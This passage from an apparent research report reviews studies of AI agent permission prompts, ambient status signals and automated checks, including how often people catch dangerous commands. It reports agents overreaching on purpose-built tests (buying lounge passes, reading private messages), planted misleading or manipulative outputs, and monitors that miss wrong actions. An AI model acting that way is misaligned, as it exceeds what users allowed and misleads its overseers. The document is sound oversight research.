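Waiting 90 seconds costs little for most of an assistant's requests. In the earlier ticket example, waiting had an expected cost of $4 an hour, so this delay costs ten cents, while a dialog that interrupts the letter costs $1.00 in attention. If 20% less frustration reduced that attention cost by 20%, the delay would save 20 cents. That assumption is generous, because a questionnaire about frustration doesn't measure money or time. But the time limit makes the approach fairly safe to try. If a reservation expires in a minute, the dialog opens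 whatever the user is doing.

In a preliminary test, Oasis and its users agreed on only 43% of breakpoints in programming and 40% in diagram editing, and Oasis was often wrong about their size. For the main experiment, Iqbal and Bailey retrained it to look for breakpoints of any size, and it found 59% of them in programming and 52% in diagram editing. Waiting for a breakpoint still reduced frustration, so a scheduler apparently doesn't have to find every breakpoint.

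It does have to see what the user is doing. The add-on for the programming software reported about 370 kinds of event. An assistant that waited for the end of a paragraph would need similar access to the word processor, and a user might reasonably refuse to let an agent watch their typing just to time its questions better.

The students wanted notifications about their task at the smaller breaks during it, and general news after they had left it. An assistant could likewise ask about the letter at the end of a paragraph and hold the old-mail request until the user closes the file. Waiting for even smaller breaks probably wouldn't help, since Iqbal and Bailey report that interrupting at very small boundaries has not proved better than interrupting immediately. A dialog that waits only for a pause in typing may therefore be just as disruptive as one that doesn't wait.

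All of these notifications gave information, such as a link to sample code, and none required a decision that the user could get wrong. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises brain-imaging research on warnings, which are closer to permission prompts. Messages that arrived during another task competed with it for mental resources, and people tended to disregard them. They disregarded the same warning far less when it arrived at a less demanding moment. If this is also true of agents' prompts, good timing would raise the detection rate and annoy users less.

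The breakpoint studies also assume that the user has a main task and the alert comes from outside it. With an agent, the user may only be waiting for it. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent work, and eleven said they sometimes switched to another work task. A question disrupts a user who is watching very little. A user who has switched is in a harder position than the students in the Oasis experiment, because part of their attention stays on the agent, which might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment.

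### Browser warnings in everyday use

*Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, examined more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to people during ordinary browsing, rather than in a laboratory, where participants know they are being studied. The data covered May and June 2013 and came from users who had agreed to share it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings* (2013).

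Browsers show malware warnings for sites that may install harmful software and phishing warnings for sites that may trick people into giving away passwords. An SSL warning means the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site.

| Warning | Share of warnings that users continued through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | About 10% |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | About 25% |
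| Firefox, SSL | 33% |
| Chrome, SSL | 70% |

Akhawe and Felt conclude that security warnings can work, contrary to popular opinion and much earlier research. Firefox users turned back at nine out of ten malware and phishing warnings (top row) while using their own computers with nobody watching. That is hard to reconcile with Raskin's view that people dismiss warnings by reflex.

The gap between the two SSL figures suggests that design matters, but it doesn't show how much. Firefox's warning looked different, and a user who chose to continue had to get through a second dialog. The two browsers also had different users, who may have visited different sites.

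These percentages are not detection rates, which the researchers could have calculated only if they had known which sites were dangerous. A badly configured site can trigger an SSL warning just as an attack can, and someone who continues to a harmless site has made the right decision. The percentages also can't be compared directly with Claude Code's 97% approval rate, because most of the agent's requests are fine and most of the sites flagged for malware probably aren't.

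Users have more reason to press Allow on an agent's request than to click through a browser warning, because refusing the agent may stall a job they want finished, while a browser user can often find the same thing on another site. Malware warnings are also rare for most people, whereas a coding agent that asks about every command can produce dozens of prompts in an afternoon. The browser figures therefore show what a blocking prompt can achieve when people seldom see one. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reported that Akhawe and Felt recommended limiting the number of warnings.

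### Dialogs that direct attention to one field

Even a user who stops at a dialog may overlook the information most important to the decision. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, 2013) tested dialogs with "attractors", which direct attention to that information. Some attractors were purely visual, while others temporarily kept the user from choosing the risky option.

In two of the three experiments, participants visited what looked like an outside website and saw a dialog asking to install software. The dialog appeared to come from their own operating system and contained clues that the software might be harmful. Participants were significantly less likely to ignore those clues when an attractor held back the risky option.

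The third experiment is more relevant to an agent that keeps asking. Participants repeatedly saw similar dialogs, with an attractor on a field that told them nothing useful. Then the field changed to contain critical information. Those who had seen the attractors that held back the risky option were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision than those who had seen an ordinary dialog, so the attractors still helped after repetition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite this result. However, the share of people making an informed decision could still be low. If one person in ten did so with an ordinary dialog, two or three in ten would do so with an attractor.

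Raskin's objection to typed confirmations applies less to an attractor that directs the user to a fact that could be wrong. For the ticket, the Buy button might stay inactive until the user selects the travel date from a short list. Suppose this takes five seconds, or about four cents of the user's time, and raises the detection rate from 20% to 40%. If a $600 ticket has a 2% chance of being wrong, the extra detection is worth $2.40 per purchase on average.

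The designer of an installation dialog knows in advance which field deserves attention. An agent's requests vary more, and the critical field may be the date on a ticket, the recipient of an email or the number of messages to be deleted. The harness should choose which field to emphasize by type of action, so that every email request draws attention to the recipient, however sure the agent is of the address.

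Requiring more effort from the user doesn't always make a warning more effective. In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes made manipulative recommendations. Without a warning, participants followed 71.7% of those recommendations. When a separate program warned them as soon as it detected manipulation, the rate fell to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the rate was 63.0%, which didn't differ reliably from either of the other two.

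The experiment had about 30 people in each group, too few to show that the written response made things worse, but it gives no reason to add one. An attractor also adds friction, but it points to a particular fact, while a request to write something may leave people no clearer about what to check.

### Habituation and warnings that change their appearance

Habituation can begin the second time someone sees a warning. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) showed people repeated security warnings while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. It fell much less when the warning was "polymorphic", meaning that its appearance changed with each exposure. A separate experiment that tracked mouse movements also suggested that polymorphic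 warnings reduce habituation.

People may still obey a warning even when brain scans show that they are processing it less. Vance and colleagues addressed this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) with a three-week field experiment. Participants installed apps on their mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions those apps requested. They heeded the standard warnings less and less over time. With changing warnings, caution declined more slowly, and most of it remained at the end.

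The same paper reports a five-day laboratory experiment in which participants' attention to warnings partly recovered overnight. Turan's simulated reviewer never recovers its attention, and a person in a long session with a coding agent has no overnight break in which to do so.

Of these older alerts, app permission warnings are the most like an agent's requests, because in both cases the user decides whether to let software do something. But the warnings are much less frequent. Someone who installs an app a day for three weeks sees 21 warnings, while an agent could ask that many questions in an hour.

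The differences in content between an agent's requests may not be enough to keep users alert. If every card has the same frame and the same Allow button in the same place, a user can learn to respond to the card's appearance without reading the words. Changing the appearance at random creates other problems, though. Users can no longer rely on colour or position to mean anything, and moving the buttons around would cause mistakes. A new colour would not help screen reader users, and reordering the buttons could make the cards much harder for them to use.

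It seems safer to vary a card's appearance according to the request. A ticket card could show the date on a small calendar, and a deletion card could show a few of the messages to be deleted. Unusual requests would then look different from routine ones, which would look alike. Vance and colleagues varied the appearance of warnings without tying it to risk in this way, so the suggestion goes somewhat beyond their evidence.

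### Tiered drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals provide the closest precedent for using several forms of alert in one system. When a clinician orders a drug that could interact badly with another the patient is taking, the ordering software shows an alert. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared 71,350 such alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same list of interactions.

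One hospital graded its drug interaction alerts by severity. For the most severe interactions, the clinician had to drop one of the drugs to continue. For moderate ones, the alert interrupted the clinician, who could override it by giving a reason. For the mildest, the screen displayed information without interrupting. The other hospital showed its alerts in the same interruptive form regardless of severity.

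| Severity | Alerts accepted at the tiered hospital | Alerts accepted at the untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate is unsurprising because the software gave clinicians no other choice. The second row is more informative because clinicians at both hospitals could override these alerts, yet those at the tiered hospital accepted them nearly three times as often. A likely reason is that the software there didn't also interrupt them about mild interactions, which fits the argument about a shared attention budget. But clinicians weren't randomly assigned to the hospitals, and the two staffs may have differed in their habits or their patients.

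Even where every alert looked alike (right-hand column), clinicians still accepted the severe ones more than three times as often as the moderate ones. They were evidently reading some of the alerts they dismissed, or already knew which combinations were dangerous.

A clinician who overrides a drug alert has chosen the drug, knows the patient and may have a good reason. An agent's user often lacks that kind of knowledge. Someone asked to approve the deletion of three database clusters may never have heard of them. Accepting a drug alert also means dropping or changing one's own order, while accepting an agent's request means letting the agent go ahead. Refusing the request is therefore the closer equivalent to accepting a drug alert, and it is easier in one respect, because the user isn't giving up their own plan.

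The hospital's tiers also depended on a list of known drug interactions that specialists had graded in advance. A personal assistant has no such list, but its developers could grade types of action beforehand, as the urgency-by-reversibility grid does. This would not settle cases that depend on context, such as the airline's notice among the newsletters. Drug interactions are easier to grade in advance because two drugs that interact usually do so in any patient.

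### A near-hard stop that delayed treatment

Because clinicians override so many alerts, a hospital might consider making some nearly impossible to override. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of such an alert. It was designed to prevent an interaction between warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to either receive the alert or join a control group.

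A response counted as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful for 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 cases (14%) in the control group. On this measure, which the trial set out to improve, the alert worked far better than most interventions in this field.

The researchers nevertheless ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, about one for every 49 alerts. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate of the rate, and the success measure doesn't count the bleeds the alert prevented, so we can't tell from these figures whether it did more good than harm. They do show that an alert can stop a high proportion of actions and still hurt someone by stopping some of them.

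Designers of agents can easily miss this because refusal looks safe. An agent that cancels an action when nobody answers, or a mode that refuses anything the user hasn't already allowed, also imposes a hard stop, and the harm comes from the delay. In the trial, a clinician was at least present and trying to get past the alert, but a user who has left an agent running overnight may not learn until morning that it stopped at eleven.

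A hard stop is therefore easiest to justify where waiting does little harm. A standing rule against permanently deleting mail does almost no harm when it blocks a deletion the user wanted. A rule against non-refundable purchases could strand a traveller if the last seat home that evening is non-refundable. A user who wants that rule anyway needs a way to override it before the seat is gone.

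## Experiments with agents: ambient signals and timing

A drug alert appears once, when a clinician places an order. An agent, by contrast, may work for ten minutes while its user does something else, and it can go wrong at any point. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 people who use AI tools to produce text, images or code. Twelve moved on to other tasks during long jobs, and several kept switching back to check because they had no other way to follow the agent's progress.

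### The Sidekick window

Sidekick is a program that reports on a computer-use agent, which operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. While the agent works in the background, Sidekick keeps a small window on top of the user's other windows. This window shows a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour.

After each action, a second AI model compares screenshots from before and after. It judges whether the result fits the user's request or the agent's current subgoal, and Sidekick counts consecutive failures. The window starts green, then turns yellow when the count passes three, orange when it passes six and red when it passes eight, at which point Sidekick pauses the agent. One successful action resets the count, so an agent that failed at every other step would stay green.

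Besides changing colour, Sidekick plays a summary when the user returns to the agent, with speech and a replay of the agent's steps, and then marks the most recent changes on the screen. If the user stays to watch, it reads the agent's reasoning aloud and highlights each click.

Chang and colleagues tested it with 30 people who played a teaching assistant with two jobs at once. They solved two-digit sums while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. The researchers had told the agent to put two mistakes into each column after filling it. A correct entry earned three points and a wrong one lost 12, because participants in pilot tests had overlooked mistakes when the penalty was smaller. A correct sum earned one point and a wrong one lost one.

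Each participant did eight sessions of eight minutes, two alone and two with each of three interfaces. The interfaces were an ordinary chat with the agent, the chat plus a small text window whose colour never changed, and the chat plus Sidekick.

| Condition | Total score | Spreadsheet score | Wrong entries left | Seconds per visit to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 115.2 | | | |
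| Chat | 148.4 | 78.9 | 2.51 | 12.8 |
| Chat and text window | 138.6 | 68.9 | 2.32 | 10.5 |
| Chat and Sidekick | 162.4 | 98.4 | 1.31 | 8.6 |

Participants left significantly fewer wrong entries with Sidekick than with either alternative, without watching the agent more. They switched tasks about 12 or 13 times a session with each interface, and neither the number of switches nor the time per visit differed significantly.

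Sidekick's advantage over plain chat is less certain when the two jobs are scored together. Its 14-point lead in total score was not statistically significant (p = .079), so it could be due to chance. One reason for the uncertain result may be that participants earned fewer points for arithmetic with Sidekick (about 64, after subtracting spreadsheet scores from the totals) than with chat (69). That difference wasn't significant either, but it fits one participant's complaint that "Too many things going on split my attention".

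The size of Sidekick's spreadsheet lead also depends on the scoring. Adding back the penalties gives roughly 38 correct entries with Sidekick and 36 with chat, so about 14 points of the 20-point lead came from having 1.2 fewer mistakes, at 12 points each. Someone who cared less about mistakes would gain less from Sidekick, and would probably also check for them less.

### What the colour contributed

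The experiment had no condition in which only the colour changed, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the colour rather than the speech, thumbnails or replay. There is also reason to doubt that the colour revealed the planted mistakes, because the agent made them two at a time and the window turns yellow only after four failures in a row.

People could still tell from the colour that the agent was stuck, and 21 participants said it helped them see the agent's state and step in. But participants seem more likely to have found the wrong scores through the replay and the marks on recent changes. The agent planted its mistakes after filling each column, so they would have been among the latest changes when a participant checked. One participant said they usually checked "the cell it just finished". An agent's ordinary mistakes could be anywhere in the column, so checking only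 the latest cell would miss most of them.

A designer who adds a coloured dot to a chat window therefore shouldn't expect Sidekick's results. The dot may help the user notice a stalled job, but finding a wrong entry still requires a way to see what the agent changed.

### False reassurance from a static signal

The text window gave participants more information than chat alone, but their average total was ten points lower with it. Chang and colleagues don't report that difference as significant, so the window may have done no harm, but it didn't measurably help. One participant said the unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine", and another couldn't read the text while doing sums.

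On average, people left about as many wrong entries with the text window as with chat, but the same calculation as before gives only 32 correct entries, four fewer than with chat. People may have been slow to notice that the agent had stalled, which would explain the difference, but the study doesn't test this directly.

Sidekick's own window could become a static signal if agents improve. An agent that hardly ever fails four times in a row would keep it green for weeks, and the user might start to read green as "correct", when it only means that the checking model hasn't found a run of failures. Suppose the travel assistant has the wrong Friday. It could still find a flight, choose a seat and enter the passenger's name without a failed step, and each screenshot would match its current subgoal, so the window would be green when the assistant bought the ticket.

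Part of the remedy is to show the content of the work along with its status. A user who reads "Booking Friday, October 23" can tell whether the agent has the right date, which a green window doesn't show. The signal should also show when the monitoring program last checked the agent, because the last colour may stay on the screen if that program crashes.

In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that an interface should show when the agent can't establish the current state of a task. Their prototype, Orvlet, shows each task as a small pill at the edge of the screen. The pill turns semi-transparent after three seconds if it needs nothing from the user. When Orvlet lacks information, it posts a question there without taking keyboard focus and leaves the question up until the user reads or dismisses it. This design suits background music, one of the prototype's uses, but Jin and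 colleagues report no user study. Fading also makes an out-of-date status harder to notice.

### When a programming assistant should speak

For *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues built Codellaborator, a programming assistant that offers help without being asked. It follows what someone does in a code editor and decides when to send a message or change the code. It ran on GPT-4, and its timing rules drew on earlier research on task breakpoints.

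Eighteen computer science students did three short programming tasks, each with a different version of the agent. One version only answered requests. Another stepped in on its own initiative but had no visible presence in the editor. The full version also stepped in, showed its cursor moving through the code with a label such as "Thinking...", and could attach a conversation to a particular line.

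| When the assistant stepped in | How students responded |
|---|---|
| After the student pasted several lines of code | They engaged with 73% of the interventions |
| After the student wrote a comment in the code | They engaged with 69%, though some comments were only notes to themselves |
| After the student ran the program | They engaged with 67% |
| After the student finished a block of code | They ignored about half |
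| After the student kept some code selected for 15 seconds | Some found it unexpected, because they select code to help themselves concentrate |
| After 30 seconds without activity | Many were thinking and didn't want help yet |

Across all six rules, the assistant intervened 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive, meaning they stopped to deal with the assistant and got nothing useful from it.

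Finishing a block of code and running a program are both breakpoints, but the students responded much less to messages sent after they finished a block. After a run, the assistant could discuss an error or a result. After a finished block, it often just acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed anything else. A well-timed message still has to contain something worth reading. The result for inactivity also suggests that an idle keyboard is not a reliable sign that the user is free, since a user who has stopped typing may be thinking through a difficult part of the work.

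The evidence on visibility is weaker. On a seven-point scale, students rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that only answered, 4.6 for the invisible one and 3.8 for the full one. Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible cursor and attached conversations reduced disruption, but the difference between the invisible and full versions wasn't significant. Ratings of how well students knew what the assistant was doing followed a similar pattern, at 6.6, 4.2 and 5.4. Eight students said the assistant's presence in the editor helped them follow its work, while four found it distracting.

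Students did give a plausible explanation of why an invisible assistant is disruptive. They said it changed code while they were editing or moving to another part of the task, and they couldn't tell where it was working. Pu and colleagues recommend making the assistant more visible for more significant actions. A red underline is enough for a corrected typing error, but a student should be able to see the assistant rewriting a function. By the same reasoning, a mail agent's draft reply should appear in the thread it belongs to.

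People can know where an assistant is working without checking its work. Half the students came to rely on it to write the code while they observed and reviewed. One noticed that they were "paying less attention to what exactly was being written". Students took less time to interpret the assistant's contributions when it stepped in by itself, about 19 seconds instead of 35, but they didn't finish the tasks sooner. The shorter time could mean that the help was easier to understand or that students examined it less closely.

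A field study with professionals supports the advice about breakpoints. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) gave 15 developers an assistant that offered to improve their code during five days of ordinary work. Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers that came just after a commit, which records a finished piece of work in the project's history. Of the 39 offers that came after they had turned down one of the AI's edits, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%.

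These offers differed in more than timing, since a developer who has just refused the AI's help has a reason to refuse more. The number of computers in use also fell from 18 to eight by the fifth day, so the steady response rates may partly reflect who stayed. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable. Kuo and colleagues measured when people were willing to look at an optional suggestion, but didn't measure how well they judged it.

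### Giving the user a reason to stay

A user who waits a minute or so for an agent barely has time to start anything else. Kevin Pu, who led the Codellaborator study, also led the 2026 interviews with daily users of agents. For that project, Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat in the same browser tab as the agent. Sidecar reads the agent's conversation and output but can't change the work. It lists choices the agent made that the user never specified, such as a formula for the number of dishes at a party, and suggests ideas the user might explore next.

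The researchers first tried cards that appeared during a wait and vanished if the user ignored them. These drew too much attention, so the final version keeps the cards in place and changes only the text. It also stops offering new suggestions while the user is typing to the agent.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company built small web tools or made short videos, working for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 without it. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both cases. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They also reported that their attention drifted less with Sidecar, but they rated its mental demand higher, at 5.0 out of 7 compared with 2.5 without it.

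Sidecar and Sidekick have nearly opposite aims. Sidekick lets people do other work while the agent runs, and Sidecar gives them something to do beside the agent. In a 75-second wait, the reduction from 35% to 13% amounts to about 16 seconds. Whether this helps depends on what the user would have done with the time. Some participants had been shopping or texting, but others would have reviewed a colleague's code.

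The study doesn't settle whether people who stay see more of what the agent does, which is the important question for oversight. Six participants described discovering unwanted decisions during a run, and one realised what kind of game the agent was building early enough to intervene. But ratings for "I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for" rose from 5 to 6, which wasn't significant (p = .242). With 16 people, the study could have been too small to detect a modest improvement. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so they could have missed any decision that Sidecar left out.

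### Why a signal can't stop a fast irreversible action

Mistakes in these experiments were easy to correct. A participant who found a wrong score three minutes late could type in the right one, and a programmer could change the code back. A signal that alerts the user after a mistake is almost no help when the mistake is buying a non-refundable ticket.

Timing makes this worse. Participants in the Sidekick study switched tasks about once every 40 seconds, although they had good reason to expect mistakes, but buying a ticket takes only one click. Sidekick's checking model compares screenshots from before and after an action, so it would first detect the purchase on the airline's confirmation page. A faster check or a brighter colour wouldn't help, because the purchase would already be complete.

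Sidekick holds further actions when the window turns red, which could protect the user from what the agent would have done next. But this happens only after nine failures in a row, and buying the wrong ticket would not count as a failure if the purchase matched the agent's subgoal.

A signal can help if slower, reversible steps come before the irreversible one. If the assistant takes a minute to fill in the booking form, a user who glances at "Booking Friday, October 23" can stop it before it pays. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) notes that agents proceed at a constant pace unless someone interrupts them, while users need time to inspect each step. As agents get faster, the user will have less time to notice the date.

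The user's correction also has to take effect. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents built on six AI models by adding, revising or withdrawing an instruction mid-task. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. A user who types "I meant the 16th" might therefore still get a ticket for the 23rd. A pause button that the harness enforces is safer, because it doesn't depend on the model understanding the correction.

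None of these studies compared an ambient signal with a dialog that demands an answer, but a separate experiment compared a persistent icon with an interruptive dialog. The harness needs to hold the ticket purchase before the click, whichever form the request takes.

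## Experiments with agents: approval cards and dialogs

Holding a purchase gives the user a chance to stop it, but they still have to notice that something is wrong. Recent experiments with agents have measured how often people notice a problem, how often they stop it and how much time this takes.

### A notice, an icon and a dialog

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of warning people that an agent might mislead them in *Are You Sure?*. Each of the 303 people they recruited online used an agent for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or picking a way to travel. The researchers had secretly tampered with the agent in every task. Each participant got one kind of warning throughout. The researchers later asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

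| Warning | Share who noticed a problem |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start of the session | 8.6% |
| An icon and short warning beside every reply | 20.0% |
| A dialog that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped work until the participant acknowledged it | 25.0% |

The notice did worst, and only 24% of the people who got it confirmed having seen it. The difference between the icon and the dialog is much less certain. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the icon and dialog groups had 60 people each, the five-point gap between them amounts to three people and could easily be chance.

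The dialog also had an advantage unrelated to its form, because it appeared when the output was suspicious, while the icon accompanied every reply. An icon that changed when the output was suspicious might have worked just as well. A real product would first have to detect the suspicious output, and would sometimes raise a false alarm.

Even with this advantage, three-quarters of the people who saw the dialog later reported nothing unusual. Many of those who missed the problem trusted the agent more after the session, and the increase tended to be larger with the icon or the dialog than with the notice. Some said the warnings made the system seem careful. In the dialog group, people who missed the problem rated the experience as more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 compared with 3.96 out of 5). High satisfaction ratings are therefore not evidence that a dialog has warned its users.

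### What the user can check

The dialog helped most where participants could easily check the agent's work. When the agent wrote a cover letter, 40% of people with the dialog noticed a problem, compared with 6.3% of those with the notice. For a web search, the figures were 50% and 9.8%. But when the agent recommended transport, the dialog raised the rate only from 7.9% to 15%. These figures are rough, since only about 20 people would have done each task with the dialog.

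A reader can see that a letter is bad, but has to look elsewhere to check whether the agent quoted the right fare. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should both interrupt people and make checking easy. A ticket dialog could show two alternative flights with their prices, taken directly from the airline, so the user doesn't need to search again.

Presenting more evidence doesn't always help, though. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing what Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser, had done. In the final study, 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers to research questions, and half the answers were wrong. For some questions, they had the ordinary record of the agent's steps and screenshots. For others, they also had a list of the task's requirements, each marked as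 met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each entry linked to highlighted evidence.

| | Ordinary record | Record with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance. The clearest effect was that people felt more confident when they were wrong.

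Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 12 people had Magentic-UI calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

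An approval card could produce the same false confidence. In the final study, the researchers wrote the requirement marks by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement could have a green tick because the agent mistakenly reported meeting it. A ticket card with ticks beside "Friday" and "Under $650" would look as if someone had checked both, even if the ticks reflected only the agent's account.

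Listing assumptions is more promising, because it gives the user something to disagree with, such as "Assumes you have no bag to check in". Participants liked this feature. In a preliminary comparison of three kinds of summary, people caught 65% of wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, 52% with a cited text and 39% with a flowchart. But each kind was tested on different questions, so the list may have had easier ones.

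### How often people stop a bad action

People in these two studies reported or judged problems but didn't decide whether an agent could act. Anthropic measured that decision with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

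The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. With that many testers, chance would shift the figure by only about two percentage points. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic makes both the agent and the automated check, and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The automated check may also do less well on actions that aren't plainly dangerous, such as buying a ticket for the wrong Friday.

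The largest gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused safe commands in the study.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. The study recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for one day of email and travel arrangements. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. After exclusions, 113 people remained, each using one of three permission designs.

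| | User approves every action | Model screens actions and sends some to the user | User sets standing rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting rules |

People who approved every action (second column) stopped 60% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the required actions. That detection rate is more than four times the one in Anthropic's study, and several differences between the studies could explain it. Seven of Yan's 18 requests were overreach, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's participants read plain descriptions and had no work except supervising the assistant. They had also just answered questions about whether an assistant should buy, delete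 or read things without being asked, which probably made them more alert to overreach.

Most users of a real agent would be in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers, because bad requests are rare and users have other things to do. Yan's result shows that people can do much better when supervising is their job and the requests are easy to read.

In the earlier example of the $600 ticket, a prompt with a 13.6% detection rate saves $1.63 on average and costs 50 cents. If refusing a correct purchase costs $50, the benefit disappears once the user refuses 2.3% of them. With Yan's rates of 60% and 6%, the prompt saves $7.20 and refusals cost $2.94, so it is still worthwhile. An automated check that stopped 89% of wrong tickets would save $10.68, and could refuse about a fifth of correct purchases before it did more harm than good. Without the missing figure, Anthropic's study can't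 show whether auto mode would do more good than harm in such a case.

### Whether fewer prompts make people more careful

Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence from people of the decline Turan assumed in his simulation, though fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when in the session each tester saw the dangerous command, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have been reading less from the start.

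These testers missed five in six dangerous commands even early on, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer began by catching them all. If fatigue explains the whole decline, removing the routine prompts would raise the detection rate only to about 17%. To catch more, people would also need a reason to read the first prompt and a clearer explanation of what the command would do.

In Yan's experiment, the screening model let eight required actions through without asking and sent ten actions to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The instructions said the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so each prompt was a hint. People in this group still blocked only 54% of the overreach, slightly less than those who had to approve everything. A program can therefore choose the right actions to ask about without making users any better at judging them. However, eighteen requests in about 11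 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from screening over a working day.

The order in which a person and an automated check review an action may matter less than the quality of each review. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, auto mode let through 116, and the testers stopped six of those. The testers approved 910, and auto mode blocked 800 of those. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands a week might add more than these testers, who were answering a steady stream of prompts.

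### Rules that return the decision to the user

A standing rule could avoid this problem, since the user decides before the agent is waiting for an answer. Yan's third group set one rule for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule either let the assistant go ahead, required it to ask first or prohibited the action.

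Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four types. These people had stated a preference but left almost every decision until the assistant was about to act.

The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and participants approved 133 of them (66.8%). "Allow" rules let through another 15 actions. After adjusting for differences among the actions, Yan found that the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the screening model, but that difference was not reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

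| Overreach | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
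| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport (first row), which suggests that participants found it helpful even though the task didn't require it. Without that action, the approval rates are 32% and 61%, so the gap doesn't depend on it.

The comparison of approval rates is partly unfair, because people who objected most strongly to an action may have chosen "never" and so received no prompt. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even when the actions blocked by "never" rules are counted, 60% of overreach actions went ahead in the group with standing rules, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action.

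Yan's data don't explain why people who had set rules were more willing to approve. They apparently didn't rush, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the group that approved everything. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. In 56 cases, people were prompted about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them.

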